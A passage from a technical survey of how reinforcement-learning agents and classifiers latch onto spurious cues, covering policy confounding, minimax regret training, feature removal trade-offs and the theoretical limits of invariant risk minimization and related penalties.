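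As a remedy, the paper proposes minimax regret training, in which an adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest and the policy learns to reduce it. Regret is the gap between the policy's return in a level and the best return possible there. If a mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary can respond with levels where the cheese is elsewhere. The paper proves that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any mix of the available levels, if the policy can observe which level it is in.

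The practical methods fall short of this guarantee. For ordinary training to learn the true goal, distinguishing levels had to make up about 10 per cent of training in two of three gridworlds, and about 1 per cent in the third. The regret-based methods often succeeded with 1 per cent or less. But they have to estimate the best possible return, and in the task with keys and chests one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were too low, since high returns seldom occur by chance when chests are rare.

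The adversary also needs access to distinguishing levels, and the reward in those levels must be correct. If the training set contained no such levels, these methods worked only when the adversary could create some by editing existing ones. The designer must therefore anticipate roughly what kinds of variation matter, but doesn't need to anticipate which proxy the agent will learn.

### Which of two cues an agent follows

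When training does not separate two cues, which one the policy follows depends on the learner. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in a maze to reach an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different goal object. Brown and Young tested the agents on pairs of objects, including new combinations of colour and shape, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

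The choices were fairly consistent. The experimenters gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences considerably.

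Agents can also prefer colour to shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Both results fit the arithmetic above, in which the learner gives most of the weight to whichever cue is easier to pick up. A designer would have difficulty predicting which cue that is from the causal diagram, because the diagram doesn't show how prominent each input is to the network.

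The misleading cue in the Atari game Pong occurs naturally. The computer opponent constantly follows the ball, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's position. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that an agent with high scores in the normal game could not even catch the ball once they hid the opponent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report large performance drops across several algorithms and architectures when they tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games used in training. They attribute these drops to shortcuts.

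In Pong, removing an input did fix the problem. Delfosse and colleagues built an agent that converts the screen into named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and then chooses its action from those. Deleting the distance to the opponent's paddle forced the agent to rely on the ball. The method needs a system that identifies the objects, and the experimenters supplied this information from the game itself. Somebody also has to notice the problem, and on standard maps of which pixels influenced the agent, it had appeared to choose its moves for sensible reasons.

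### Correlations that the policy creates

In CoinRun, the correlation between the coin and the right-hand end came from the designers' choice of levels. An agent can also create a correlation by always behaving in the same way. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

The main example is a maze with two exits. The agent sees a green or purple signal only once, at the start, which indicates which exit gives a reward of 1. The other exit gives a reward of -1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The agent always sees its location and can remember past observations.

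Early in training, the agent wanders, and its location carries little information about the signal. Later it consistently takes an upper route after a green signal and a lower route after a purple one. Its location then indicates which signal it saw, so the network can stop using its memory of the signal without losing any reward.

The test maze has a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one route to the other. An agent that still used the signal would cross back to the correct exit. The trained agents instead took the wrong exit, because they were now choosing it by location. Their performance on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they settled into their usual routes.

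The paper's definition compares observation with intervention. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the variables that the network uses in state $s$, and let $R^\pi(\Phi(s), a)$ be the reward for action $a$ when those variables take their present values under policy $\pi$. Writing $\text{do}(\Phi(s))$ means intervening on those variables and considering every state that shares their values, including states that the policy never visits. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

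$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \ne R^\pi(\text{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same mismatch holds for the next values of $\Phi$. In the maze, an agent that follows its habit and arrives at the green exit always receives 1. If an experimenter places it there, the reward is 1 or −1 depending on the signal.

Location and signal both cause the reward, so a mask that kept exactly the right inputs would keep both, and the network would still learn to ignore one of them. The guarantee for policies in block MDPs is that the causal ancestors of the reward are sufficient for good control, but it doesn't ensure that training will use them all. Comparing environments would not help either if the agent followed the same routes in each one, because the link between location and signal would then be equally strong in all of them.

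The failure can also occur without memory. In another gridworld, the agent observes its column and row. The best route never enters the bottom row, so the policy can ignore the row. If an obstacle forces the agent into the bottom row, a policy that ignores the row can't adjust its actions to the new position.

Suau and colleagues tried to weaken these correlations by broadening the agent's experience. One algorithm they used, deep Q-learning, trains on a store of past experience, which includes actions taken under earlier policies. Agents continued to do well on the icy maze when the store held the last 100,000 steps, but when it held only the last 10,000, they deteriorated unless they kept taking random actions 10 per cent of the time. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains on data from the current policy, also improved when random actions replaced 20 per cent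 of the agent's choices. But this much randomness was not enough in a third gridworld, where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door. Random actions can also be unsafe outside a simulator.

### The advantage function as a partial remedy

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies a remedy that changes how the agent learns from each action without changing its behaviour. In this paper's version of the key task, the agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 6 and sees its location and whether it has the key. Training always starts at cell 2, so an agent that has learned the task will have the key whenever it reaches cell 6, next to the door. There it can ignore the key input and move right. This habit fails if a test starts at cell 6 without the key.

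Policy-gradient methods make an action more or less likely in proportion to a score. One possible score is the action's value $Q$, the expected return after taking it. At cell 6, moving right has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. A score of 0 leads to no update, so the agent learns nothing directly from moving right without the key, but it becomes more likely to move right each time it does so with the key.

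The advantage subtracts the average value $V$ of the situation as the network represents it:

$$A = Q - V.$$

If a network uses only location and the policy moves at random, the agent has the key on 83.2 per cent of its visits to cell 6, and the average value there is 0.695. Moving right from that cell has an advantage of 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. Failures are rarer than successes, but each one produces a larger update in the opposite direction.

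Suau proves that the advantage can always be written as

$$A = \bigl(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\bigr),$$

where $P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is the probability of this state and action among all those that the network treats as the same situation, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the others. As a pair becomes more common, the first factor shrinks. Once the policy picks the best action 90 per cent of the time, moving right with the key has an advantage of only 0.006, so training has almost stopped reinforcing the habit. Without the key, the advantage is −0.994.

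Subtracting $V$ does not change the expected update, but it can change individual updates because each uses a limited batch of experience, which may contain no visits to cell 6 without the key. Training on $Q$ would then push the policy strongly towards moving right, and training on the advantage only weakly. In all three gridworlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well on the altered tests and agents trained on $Q$ did poorly. Larger batches helped the agents trained on $Q$ in two of the gridworlds but had little effect in the icy maze.

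The PPO agents in the earlier paper failed even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this to most implementations normalising the advantages within each batch, which removes the scaling effect. In the key task, agents trained with normalised advantages did fail the altered test.

The advantage function can slow the formation of a habit while the agent still has varied experience, but it can't supply missing experience. When the policy picks the best action 90 per cent of the time, the probability of being at cell 6 without the key rounds to zero. A large negative advantage for moving right there has no effect if the agent never visits that state. Suau doesn't claim that the network is guaranteed to learn the true causes, and tested the idea only in small gridworlds designed to expose the problem.

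### When removal itself lowers accuracy

The spurious feature may also have been doing something useful. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this in a setting that seems to favour removal. The core features $z$ determine both the target and the spurious feature $s$ exactly:

$$y = \theta^{*\top} z, \qquad s = \beta^{*\top} z.$$

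$s$ adds no information about $y$ beyond what $z$ contains. A core model receives only $z$, and a full model receives $z$ and $s$. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Each model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do.

In their simplest example, the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. The core model learns $2z_1$ and gives $z_2$ no weight, since it never saw $z_2$ vary. The full model can fit the example with smaller weights by splitting the 2 between $z_1$ and $s$:

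$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2.$$

The full model in effect gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$, while the core model gives it a weight of 0. The true weight is 2, so removing $s$ increases the error whenever $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4.

The general result has the same form. Let $\Pi$ project onto the directions in which the training data vary. The core model learns the correct weights in those directions and zero in the rest. The full model gives $s$ the weight

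$$w = \frac{\theta^{*\top}\Pi\beta^*}{1 + \beta^{*\top}\Pi\beta^*},$$

which amounts to guessing $w\beta^*$ in the unseen directions. Write $u = (I - \Pi)\theta^*$ and $v = (I - \Pi)\beta^*$ for the unseen parts of the true weights, and let $\Sigma = E[zz^\top]$ describe how the features vary in the test group. The core model's error is $u^\top\Sigma u$ and the full model's is $(u - wv)^\top\Sigma(u - wv)$. Expanding the second expression shows that removal increases the error exactly when

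$$w^2\, v^\top\Sigma v < 2w\, u^\top\Sigma v.$$

Removing the spurious feature hurts only if the feature and the target are related in the same direction in the unseen data as in the training data, and $w$ is not too large.

Because $\Sigma$ differs between groups, removal can help one group and hurt another. Suppose the true weights are $(2, 2, 2)$ and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and the only training example has a non-zero value only for $z_1$. The full model's implied weights are $(2, 2, -2)$ and the core model's are $(2, 0, 0)$. Removing $s$ therefore hurts a group that varies mainly in $z_2$ and helps one that varies mainly in $z_3$. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the data so that $s$ and $y$ are independent does not determine which model is more accurate.

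### Results on faces and comments

The experiments use real data and non-linear models or text features, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the models predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was a record of whether the person was wearing earrings. The core model did not receive this record, although the photographs could still show the earrings. Both models had 1,000 labelled examples. Their accuracies, in per cent, are below, along with those of a third model that adds self-training to the core model.

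| Group | Share of data | Full model | Core model | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |

Removal lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point but raised accuracy in the worst group by almost 26 points. Whether that is a failure depends on the designer's aim. Accuracy fell for people for whom earrings and lipstick went together and rose for the rest. The full model was also fragile. Its accuracy would fall to 66.7 per cent if someone could set the earrings record for each photograph to whichever value was worse.

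In toxic comment classification, the spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", which were replaced with a neutral placeholder in the core model's input. Accuracy fell from 90.1 to 89.0 per cent. The largest accuracy gap between identity terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points on non-toxic ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", falling by 40 points on toxic comments and rising by 19 on non-toxic ones.

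Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose two spurious features both equal 1 in the single training example, where the target is 2. The full model gives each of them, and the core feature $z_1$, a weight of 2/3. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight on the other to 1. Khani and Liang tested this on CelebA by removing hair colour from a model that also used the earrings record. The results moved slightly in the predicted direction. The gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the worst earrings value grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent.

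Removal should do less harm with more labelled data, because fewer directions remain unseen. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew.

Khani and Liang also offer a remedy for designers with plenty of unlabelled data. They train the full model on the labelled examples, use it to label the unlabelled ones, and then train a core model on both sets without $s$. In the two-feature example, an unlabelled case with $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 1$ has $s = \alpha$, so the full model labels it $\alpha$. The core model then learns $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. Its predictions match the full model's but do not change if someone alters the record of $s$.

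In the linear setting, this match is exact, so the core model also inherits the full model's mistakes. If $\alpha$ were 10, self-training would give it a worse weight on $z_2$ than the zero it would otherwise have used. On CelebA, self-training did better than expected from the theory, recovering 0.7 of the lost percentage point and keeping nearly all of the gain in the worst group.

On the toxic comments, it raised accuracy from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, recovering about half of the accuracy lost through removal. Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining loss to the data. Some comments are toxic only when they refer to particular groups, and a model without the identity term as input cannot identify those cases. Some of the labels were also biased. Raters had marked "username is gay" as toxic, for instance, so part of the full model's higher accuracy came from reproducing the raters'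 prejudice.

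## What can be proved about invariance penalties

An invariance penalty acts only through training, unlike input removal, so a guarantee has to be about the rules that minimise the penalised loss. Most of the proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Even under these assumptions, they show that a penalty isolates the core features only under fairly narrow conditions, mostly in linear models.

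### From the constrained problem to IRMv1

IRM splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

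For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the constraint means that the expected label given the features is the same in every environment where those features occur. In the cow example, background violates this constraint because the share of cows among green pictures differs between the two collections.

The problem has two levels because checking one candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier on top of it in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical method in four steps, each of which makes the problem easier but has a drawback.

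*Invariant Risk Minimization* first turns the constraint into a penalty, $\lambda D(w, \Phi, e)$, where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$. With a finite $\lambda$, training can violate the constraint if doing so lowers the error enough.

Next they restrict $w$ to linear classifiers so that they can write $D$ as a formula. The obvious formula is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, but it behaves badly. Suppose the spurious feature enters the representation multiplied by a small number $c$. The best classifier undoes this by multiplying by $1/c$, so the distance grows without limit as $c$ shrinks, then drops abruptly at $c = 0$, the value we want. They therefore measure how far $w$ violates the equations that define a least-squares solution:

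$$D(w, \Phi, e) = \bigl\| \mathbb{E}^e[\Phi\Phi^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}^e[\Phi Y] \bigr\|^2.$$

This measure is smooth, and it is zero exactly when no other linear classifier does better. However, a nonlinear classifier might still detect a difference between environments that no linear one can.

The third step deals with scale. Doubling $w$ and halving $\Phi$ leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces $D$, so training could shrink the penalty without becoming any more invariant. Fixing $w$ closes this loophole. For linear models, they prove that fixing $w$ at the single number 1 is enough. A linear rule with weights $v$ has a representation with one linear classifier that is optimal everywhere exactly when

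$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

That is only one equation per environment, however many inputs there are, and the all-zero rule always satisfies it. The solutions also lie on curved surfaces, so the penalised problem isn't convex and the result of training can depend on where it starts.

Finally, they extend the penalty to other losses and to neural networks. This gives IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ is now the whole model:

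$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The derivative is zero in an environment if scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the error there. IRMv1 therefore checks only whether the predictions have the right overall scale in each environment, which is much less than the original constraint requires.

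### The linear guarantee

The main theorem in the IRM paper concerns a target $Y = \beta \cdot Z_1 + \varepsilon$, where $Z_1$ holds the core features and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The designer observes $d$ inputs, which are linear mixtures of $Z_1$ and some spurious features $Z_2$. The spurious features may depend on $Z_1$ and $\varepsilon$ differently in each environment. The theorem also assumes that a linear map can recover $Z_1$ from the inputs.

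Let $\Phi$ be a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. Suppose there are at least

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and they satisfy a technical condition that rules out redundant ones. If one linear classifier on $\Phi$ is optimal in all of them, it is then optimal on $\Phi$ in every environment with the same structure.

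With 20 inputs, the theorem requires 12 environments for a representation of rank 10 and 39 for one of rank 1. If the inputs are the pixels of an image, it requires thousands, and nobody has data from that many distinct settings. Arjovsky and colleagues consider the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

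### What a finite penalty leaves behind

An example from the same paper shows what happens between ordinary training and exact invariance. The variables form a chain, $X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2$:

$$X_1 = N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1).$$

The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The task is to predict $Y$ with a rule $aX_1 + bX_2$. Since $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ with little added noise, it predicts $Y$ better in training than the cause $X_1$ does, but an intervention on $X_2$ would break its dependence on $Y$.

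ERM on the pooled data gives $a = 1/16$ and $b = 15/16$, with a mean squared error of 0.94. Without $X_2$, the best rule is $a = 1$, and its error equals the noise variance, which averages 15. The penalty therefore has to outweigh a 16-fold increase in error.

In an environment with variance $\sigma^2$, the derivative inside the IRMv1 penalty is $-2(\sigma^2 q - b^2)$, where $q = c(1-c) + b(1-b)$ and $c = a + b$. It is zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $b = 0$ and $q = 0$, which leaves the causal rule ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) and the all-zero rule ($a = b = 0$). The causal rule has the lower error, so two environments are enough to identify it if the constraint is enforced exactly.

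With a finite $\lambda$, training minimises

$$30\bigl[(1-c)^2 + (1-b)^2\bigr] + 2b^2 + 4\lambda\bigl[(10q - b^2)^2 + (20q - b^2)^2\bigr].$$

For a small $b$, the penalty is lowest at $q = 0.06b^2$, where it equals $0.8\lambda b^4$. The value of $c$ that achieves this is about $1 + b$, which adds only terms of order $b^2$ to the error. To leading order the objective is therefore

$$30 - 60b + 0.8\lambda b^4, \qquad \text{with its minimum at} \qquad b \approx \left(\frac{18.75}{\lambda}\right)^{1/3}.$$

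The table gives the exact solutions. Its last column shows the error in a new environment where $X_2$ is always 100, averaged over the same two noise levels.

| Rule | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Training error | Error with $X_2 = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.94 | 8,817 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.977 | 0.115 | 11.9 | 148 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.999 | 0.026 | 14.2 | 21.8 |
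| $X_2$ removed | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Making $\lambda$ a hundred times larger reduces the weight $b$ on $X_2$ by a factor of only about 4.4. The weight never reaches zero, because near $b = 0$ the gain from using $X_2$ is proportional to $b$ and the penalty is proportional to $b^4$. Arjovsky and colleagues also imagine an environment where $X_2$ is always $10^6$. The rule trained with $\lambda = 10^6$ would be wrong by about 26,000 there, and reducing the error to 1 would take a $\lambda$ of about $1.9 \times 10^{19}$.

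Some penalties can bring a weight to exactly zero at a finite strength. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study a model in which a feature's weight is the product of two parameters, $w\theta$, as when a signal passes through two layers. Ordinary weight decay of strength $\mu$ acts on both. They compare a penalty on $w^2$, with strength $\lambda_2$, and a penalty on $(w\theta)^2$, with strength $\lambda_4$. If $s$ is the strength of the feature's association with the target, $m$ the curvature of the loss and $\kappa$ the feature's sensitivity to the environment, the final weight is

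$$|w\theta| = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ s - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\kappa)}\bigr)}{m + \lambda_4\kappa}.$$

A shortcut with $s = m = \kappa = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.9 without a penalty and exactly zero once $\lambda_2$ reaches 9.9. With the other penalty, its weight is still 0.009 at $\lambda_4 = 99$. A more stable feature, with $\kappa = 0.1$ and the same other values, has nonzero weight until $\lambda_2$ reaches 99. Any $\lambda_2$ between 9.9 and 99 therefore eliminates the shortcut and keeps the stable feature, though at a weight of 0.67 or less.

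According to this analysis, penalties that match average features across environments can eliminate a shortcut, while those that match only feature covariances can shrink it but not eliminate it. Experiments with small networks agreed with these predictions. But the formula assumes that the penalty contains the correct sensitivity $\kappa$ for each feature. Wang and colleagues note that data from finitely many training environments don't determine these sensitivities without further assumptions.

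### Combinations that look stable

Even the exact constraint can admit spurious features when there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves this for classification. In the paper's model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core features are normally distributed around $y\mu_c$ in every environment, and $d_e$ spurious features are normally distributed around $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ varies between environments.

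For linear models, under mild conditions, the optimum of IRM uses only the core features if there are more than $d_e$ environments. If there are $d_e$ or fewer and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, the optimum always uses some of the unstable features.

For example, suppose two unstable features each have variance 1, with means $(1, 2)y$ in one environment and $(2, 1)y$ in the other. Their sum has mean $3y$ and the same variance in both environments, so its best coefficient is the same in both and it satisfies IRM's constraint. The general proof obtains such a combination from a direction in which the mean is proportional to the variance in every training environment.

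If we add one core feature with mean $y$ and variance 1, a classifier that uses only this feature is right 84 per cent of the time. One that also uses the sum is right 99 per cent of the time, so IRM selects the second. If the means of the unstable features become $(-1, -2)y$ in deployment, that classifier's accuracy falls to 7 per cent. A third training environment with means $(2, 2)y$ would have excluded the sum, because its mean there is $4y$.

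The sum alone is right 98 per cent of the time in training, so a rule that uses no core features can satisfy the constraint and still beat the core rule. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such rules exist whenever the unstable features are informative enough. They extend the results to several alternatives to IRM, including the penalty on the variance of the errors.

### Rules that satisfy only the scalar test

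More environments do not help if the weakness is in the relaxation. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show this with a label and two inputs, each either $1$ or $-1$. The core input $X_1$ agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in every environment. The spurious input $X_2$ agrees with it 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 75 per cent in the other. The model outputs a number, and its loss is half the squared difference between that number and the label.

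Let $u$ be the output when both inputs are $1$, and $v$ the output when $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$. By symmetry, the outputs for $X_1 = -1$ are the same numbers with the opposite sign. If $X_2$ disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$, the scalar condition behind IRMv1 becomes

$$0.9u^2 + 0.1v^2 - 0.9u + 0.1v = \beta\,\bigl[0.8(u^2 - v^2) - (u - v)\bigr].$$

The left side does not contain $\beta$, so the equation can hold for two different values of $\beta$ only if both the left side and the bracket are zero. The bracket is zero if $u = v$, which gives the invariant rule $u = v = 0.8$ or the all-zero rule. It is also zero if $u + v = 1.25$, which gives $u = 0.956$ and $v = 0.294$. This rule depends on $X_2$ but satisfies the condition in every environment of this kind. It has a lower training loss than the invariant rule, so the scalar version of IRM selects it.

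When $X_2$ disagrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, the selected rule has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant rule. As the penalty weight $\lambda$ increases, IRMv1 moves from the ERM rule towards the selected rule and relies more on $X_2$. Extra environments lead to the invariant rule only if they bring the average of $\beta$ to between 0.29 and 0.71, where that rule has the lowest training loss. The harm in this example is limited to the model's confidence. The sign of the output follows $X_1$ under all three rules, so their yes-or-no decisions are the same.

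The unrelaxed constraint does not have this problem. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments in this family determine which rules are invariant across the whole family. The same is true of almost any two environments in other families if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and their probabilities are analytic functions of a parameter that describes the environment. An analytic function's behaviour over a small range fixes its behaviour everywhere. If the probabilities are merely continuous, they can behave differently outside the training range, and even infinitely many training environments may not determine which rules are invariant across the family.

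Even when all the invariant rules have been found, IRM still has to choose between them. In another of the paper's examples, one invariant rule has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and a second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ describes the environment. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM picks the second rule, which does worse than the first wherever $\theta$ is positive.

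With finite data, an invariance that holds in the population may not hold exactly in the sample. Suppose the core input disagrees with the label exactly 25 per cent of the time in each of three environments. In a sample, the rates might be 24.5, 25.5 and 25.1 per cent. With numbers like these, the all-zero rule was the only solution to the scalar version of IRM, because the other rules no longer satisfied the condition exactly. A designer therefore can't remove the residue left by a finite $\lambda$ just by making $\lambda$ very large, and should increase it only as the sample grows.

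### Low training error can hide the shortcut

Nonlinear models have much more freedom to satisfy a penalty in training without being invariant elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that does this by drawing a ball around each cluster of unstable feature values seen in training. The network outputs only the core features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where it behaves like the ERM model.

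In high dimensions, nearly all the training data fall inside the balls. With 1,000 unstable features, the balls can be sized so that fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside them, which makes the penalty close to zero. In an environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the relation between the unstable features and the label has also reversed strongly enough, the network can be wrong more than 97 per cent of the time.

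The proof shows that the training objective cannot reliably distinguish this network from an invariant one, but not that gradient descent would find such an odd function. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the network can in effect memorise where each one lies.

A result from 2025 applies more directly to ordinary networks. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that a low training error by itself forces the IRMv1 penalty to be small. Let $g$ be the derivative in the penalty, and suppose that it changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the scale $w$ changes. Moving $w$ downhill by $|g|/L$ would then reduce the error by at least $g^2/2L$. Since the error can't fall below zero,

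$$g^2 \le 2L\,R^e \le 2L\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the total training error. If the environments are so similar that a shortcut works well in all of them, the penalty hardly registers it.

Large networks can also reach a low error by memorising exceptions. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes a network that classifies most cows by their green background and memorises the few on beaches. Its training error is close to zero, so the inequality implies that its IRMv1 penalty is also close to zero, although it will misclassify new cows on beaches.

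In one experiment, Yoshida and Slavakis made two training environments more and more alike. The model had five causal inputs, each with a true weight of 1, and five inputs that were effects of the target. As the environments converged, the mean squared error in the causal weights under IRMv1 rose from 0.49 to 0.80 and then to 1.42. The last estimate was worse than setting all five causal weights to zero, which would have given an error of 1.

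Their remedy squares the derivative for each example before averaging. This makes the penalty linear in the data distribution, which lets them extrapolate to imaginary environments that differ more than the real ones do. One version reduced the three errors to 0.22, 0.22 and 1.01, so it helped a great deal except when the environments were very similar. A second version worked better on image data, where it raised the average accuracy of IRMv1 over four datasets from 68.2 to 69.3 per cent. A drawback of the new penalty is that when the target is noisy, it isn't zero even for the correct causal rule, because individual examples still have errors.

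### When the core features settle the label

In the chain, the effect $X_2$ contained information about the target that the target's cause did not. In many classification tasks, though, the core features already contain all the information the input has about the label. People who label photographs of cows usually go by the animal's shape, so the background adds nothing once the shape is known. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRM can fail in such tasks with any number of environments.

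In their simplest example, the label equals a core bit $x_1$, and a spurious bit $x_2$ agrees with it more than half the time. Consider the rule that outputs 1 when

$$x_1 + 0.5x_2 > 0.75.$$

This rule classifies all four combinations of bits correctly, so it has zero error in every training environment and satisfies IRM's constraint when the loss is the error rate. But if $x_2$ measures colour intensity and takes the value 3 in deployment, the rule outputs 1 even when the core bit is 0.

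The general results depend on support overlap, meaning that every value a feature takes in deployment also occurred somewhere in training. For linear classification with a gap between the two classes, no algorithm can guarantee success unless the core features have support overlap. Many boundaries fit inside the gap, and the training data can't show which is right for new cases that fall between them. ERM and IRM both succeed if the core and spurious features both have support overlap, but both can fail if only the core features have it.

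Ahuja and colleagues address the last case with an information bottleneck, which favours accurate models whose output carries as little information as possible. Suppose the spurious bit agrees with the core bit 90 per cent of the time. A representation that keeps both carries 1.47 bits, and one that keeps only the core bit carries 1 bit, so the bottleneck drops the spurious bit. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the method works for linear classification if the core features have support overlap and the spurious features in training are a linear function of the core ones plus bounded noise.

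The bottleneck can't replace invariance, because a spurious feature can be both simpler than the core features and more predictive in training. The paper therefore combines the two by training with IRMv1 plus a penalty on the variance of the model's output.

In a synthetic classification task with three environments, ERM had an error rate of 42 per cent and IRM 45 per cent, and adding the bottleneck to either reduced this to zero. With six environments, the error rate was 2 per cent for ERM with the bottleneck but 43 per cent for IRM with the bottleneck. In theory, combining IRM with the bottleneck is the better choice when a designer doesn't know which kind of task it is, but the six-environment result suggests that it can be hard to make the two penalties work together.

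### How much data and computation the search needs

Even if the data determine the invariant features, finding them may take too long. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether two environments have any non-trivial invariant predictor, even when the causal relations are linear. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every instance of this problem in polynomial time. The result concerns the worst case, and the paper also gives an efficient method that works under additional conditions.

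*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* looks for hard cases among randomly generated problems. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain search problem, in which a hidden combination of a few of the many inputs predicts the target $Y$. The construction draws data from this problem separately in each environment and adds one spurious input, $\mu_e Y + \text{noise}$, where $\mu_e$ differs between environments. The hidden combination is then the only invariant direction that predicts the target.

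An exhaustive search can find that direction from a moderate amount of data. Any efficient algorithm that found it would also solve the original search problem, which contradicts the assumption. The construction needs only two environments, so the difficulty is not due to a shortage of environments. The result depends on the assumption, which resembles accepted ones about finding hidden structure in random data, but the paper does not derive it from them.

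The paper also measures the diversity of the environments with a parameter $\gamma$. In the simplest case, $\gamma$ is the largest difference between any two environments in the mean of any spurious feature. More generally, it compares these means among cases with the same core features. When environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

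$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $k$ of the $d$ dimensions are core and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Below this threshold, no method can reliably recover the core features, however much computation it uses. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required, so a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones. The formula also assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction. A large $\gamma$ that comes from one feature does not help to identify the others.

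In simulations with 20 inputs, four of them core, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core inputs correctly identified from 20 to 100 per cent. At the lower diversity, the method did no better than choosing four inputs at random, which would also identify 20 per cent on average. Even in this small problem, with only 4,845 possible sets of four inputs, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best efficient method.

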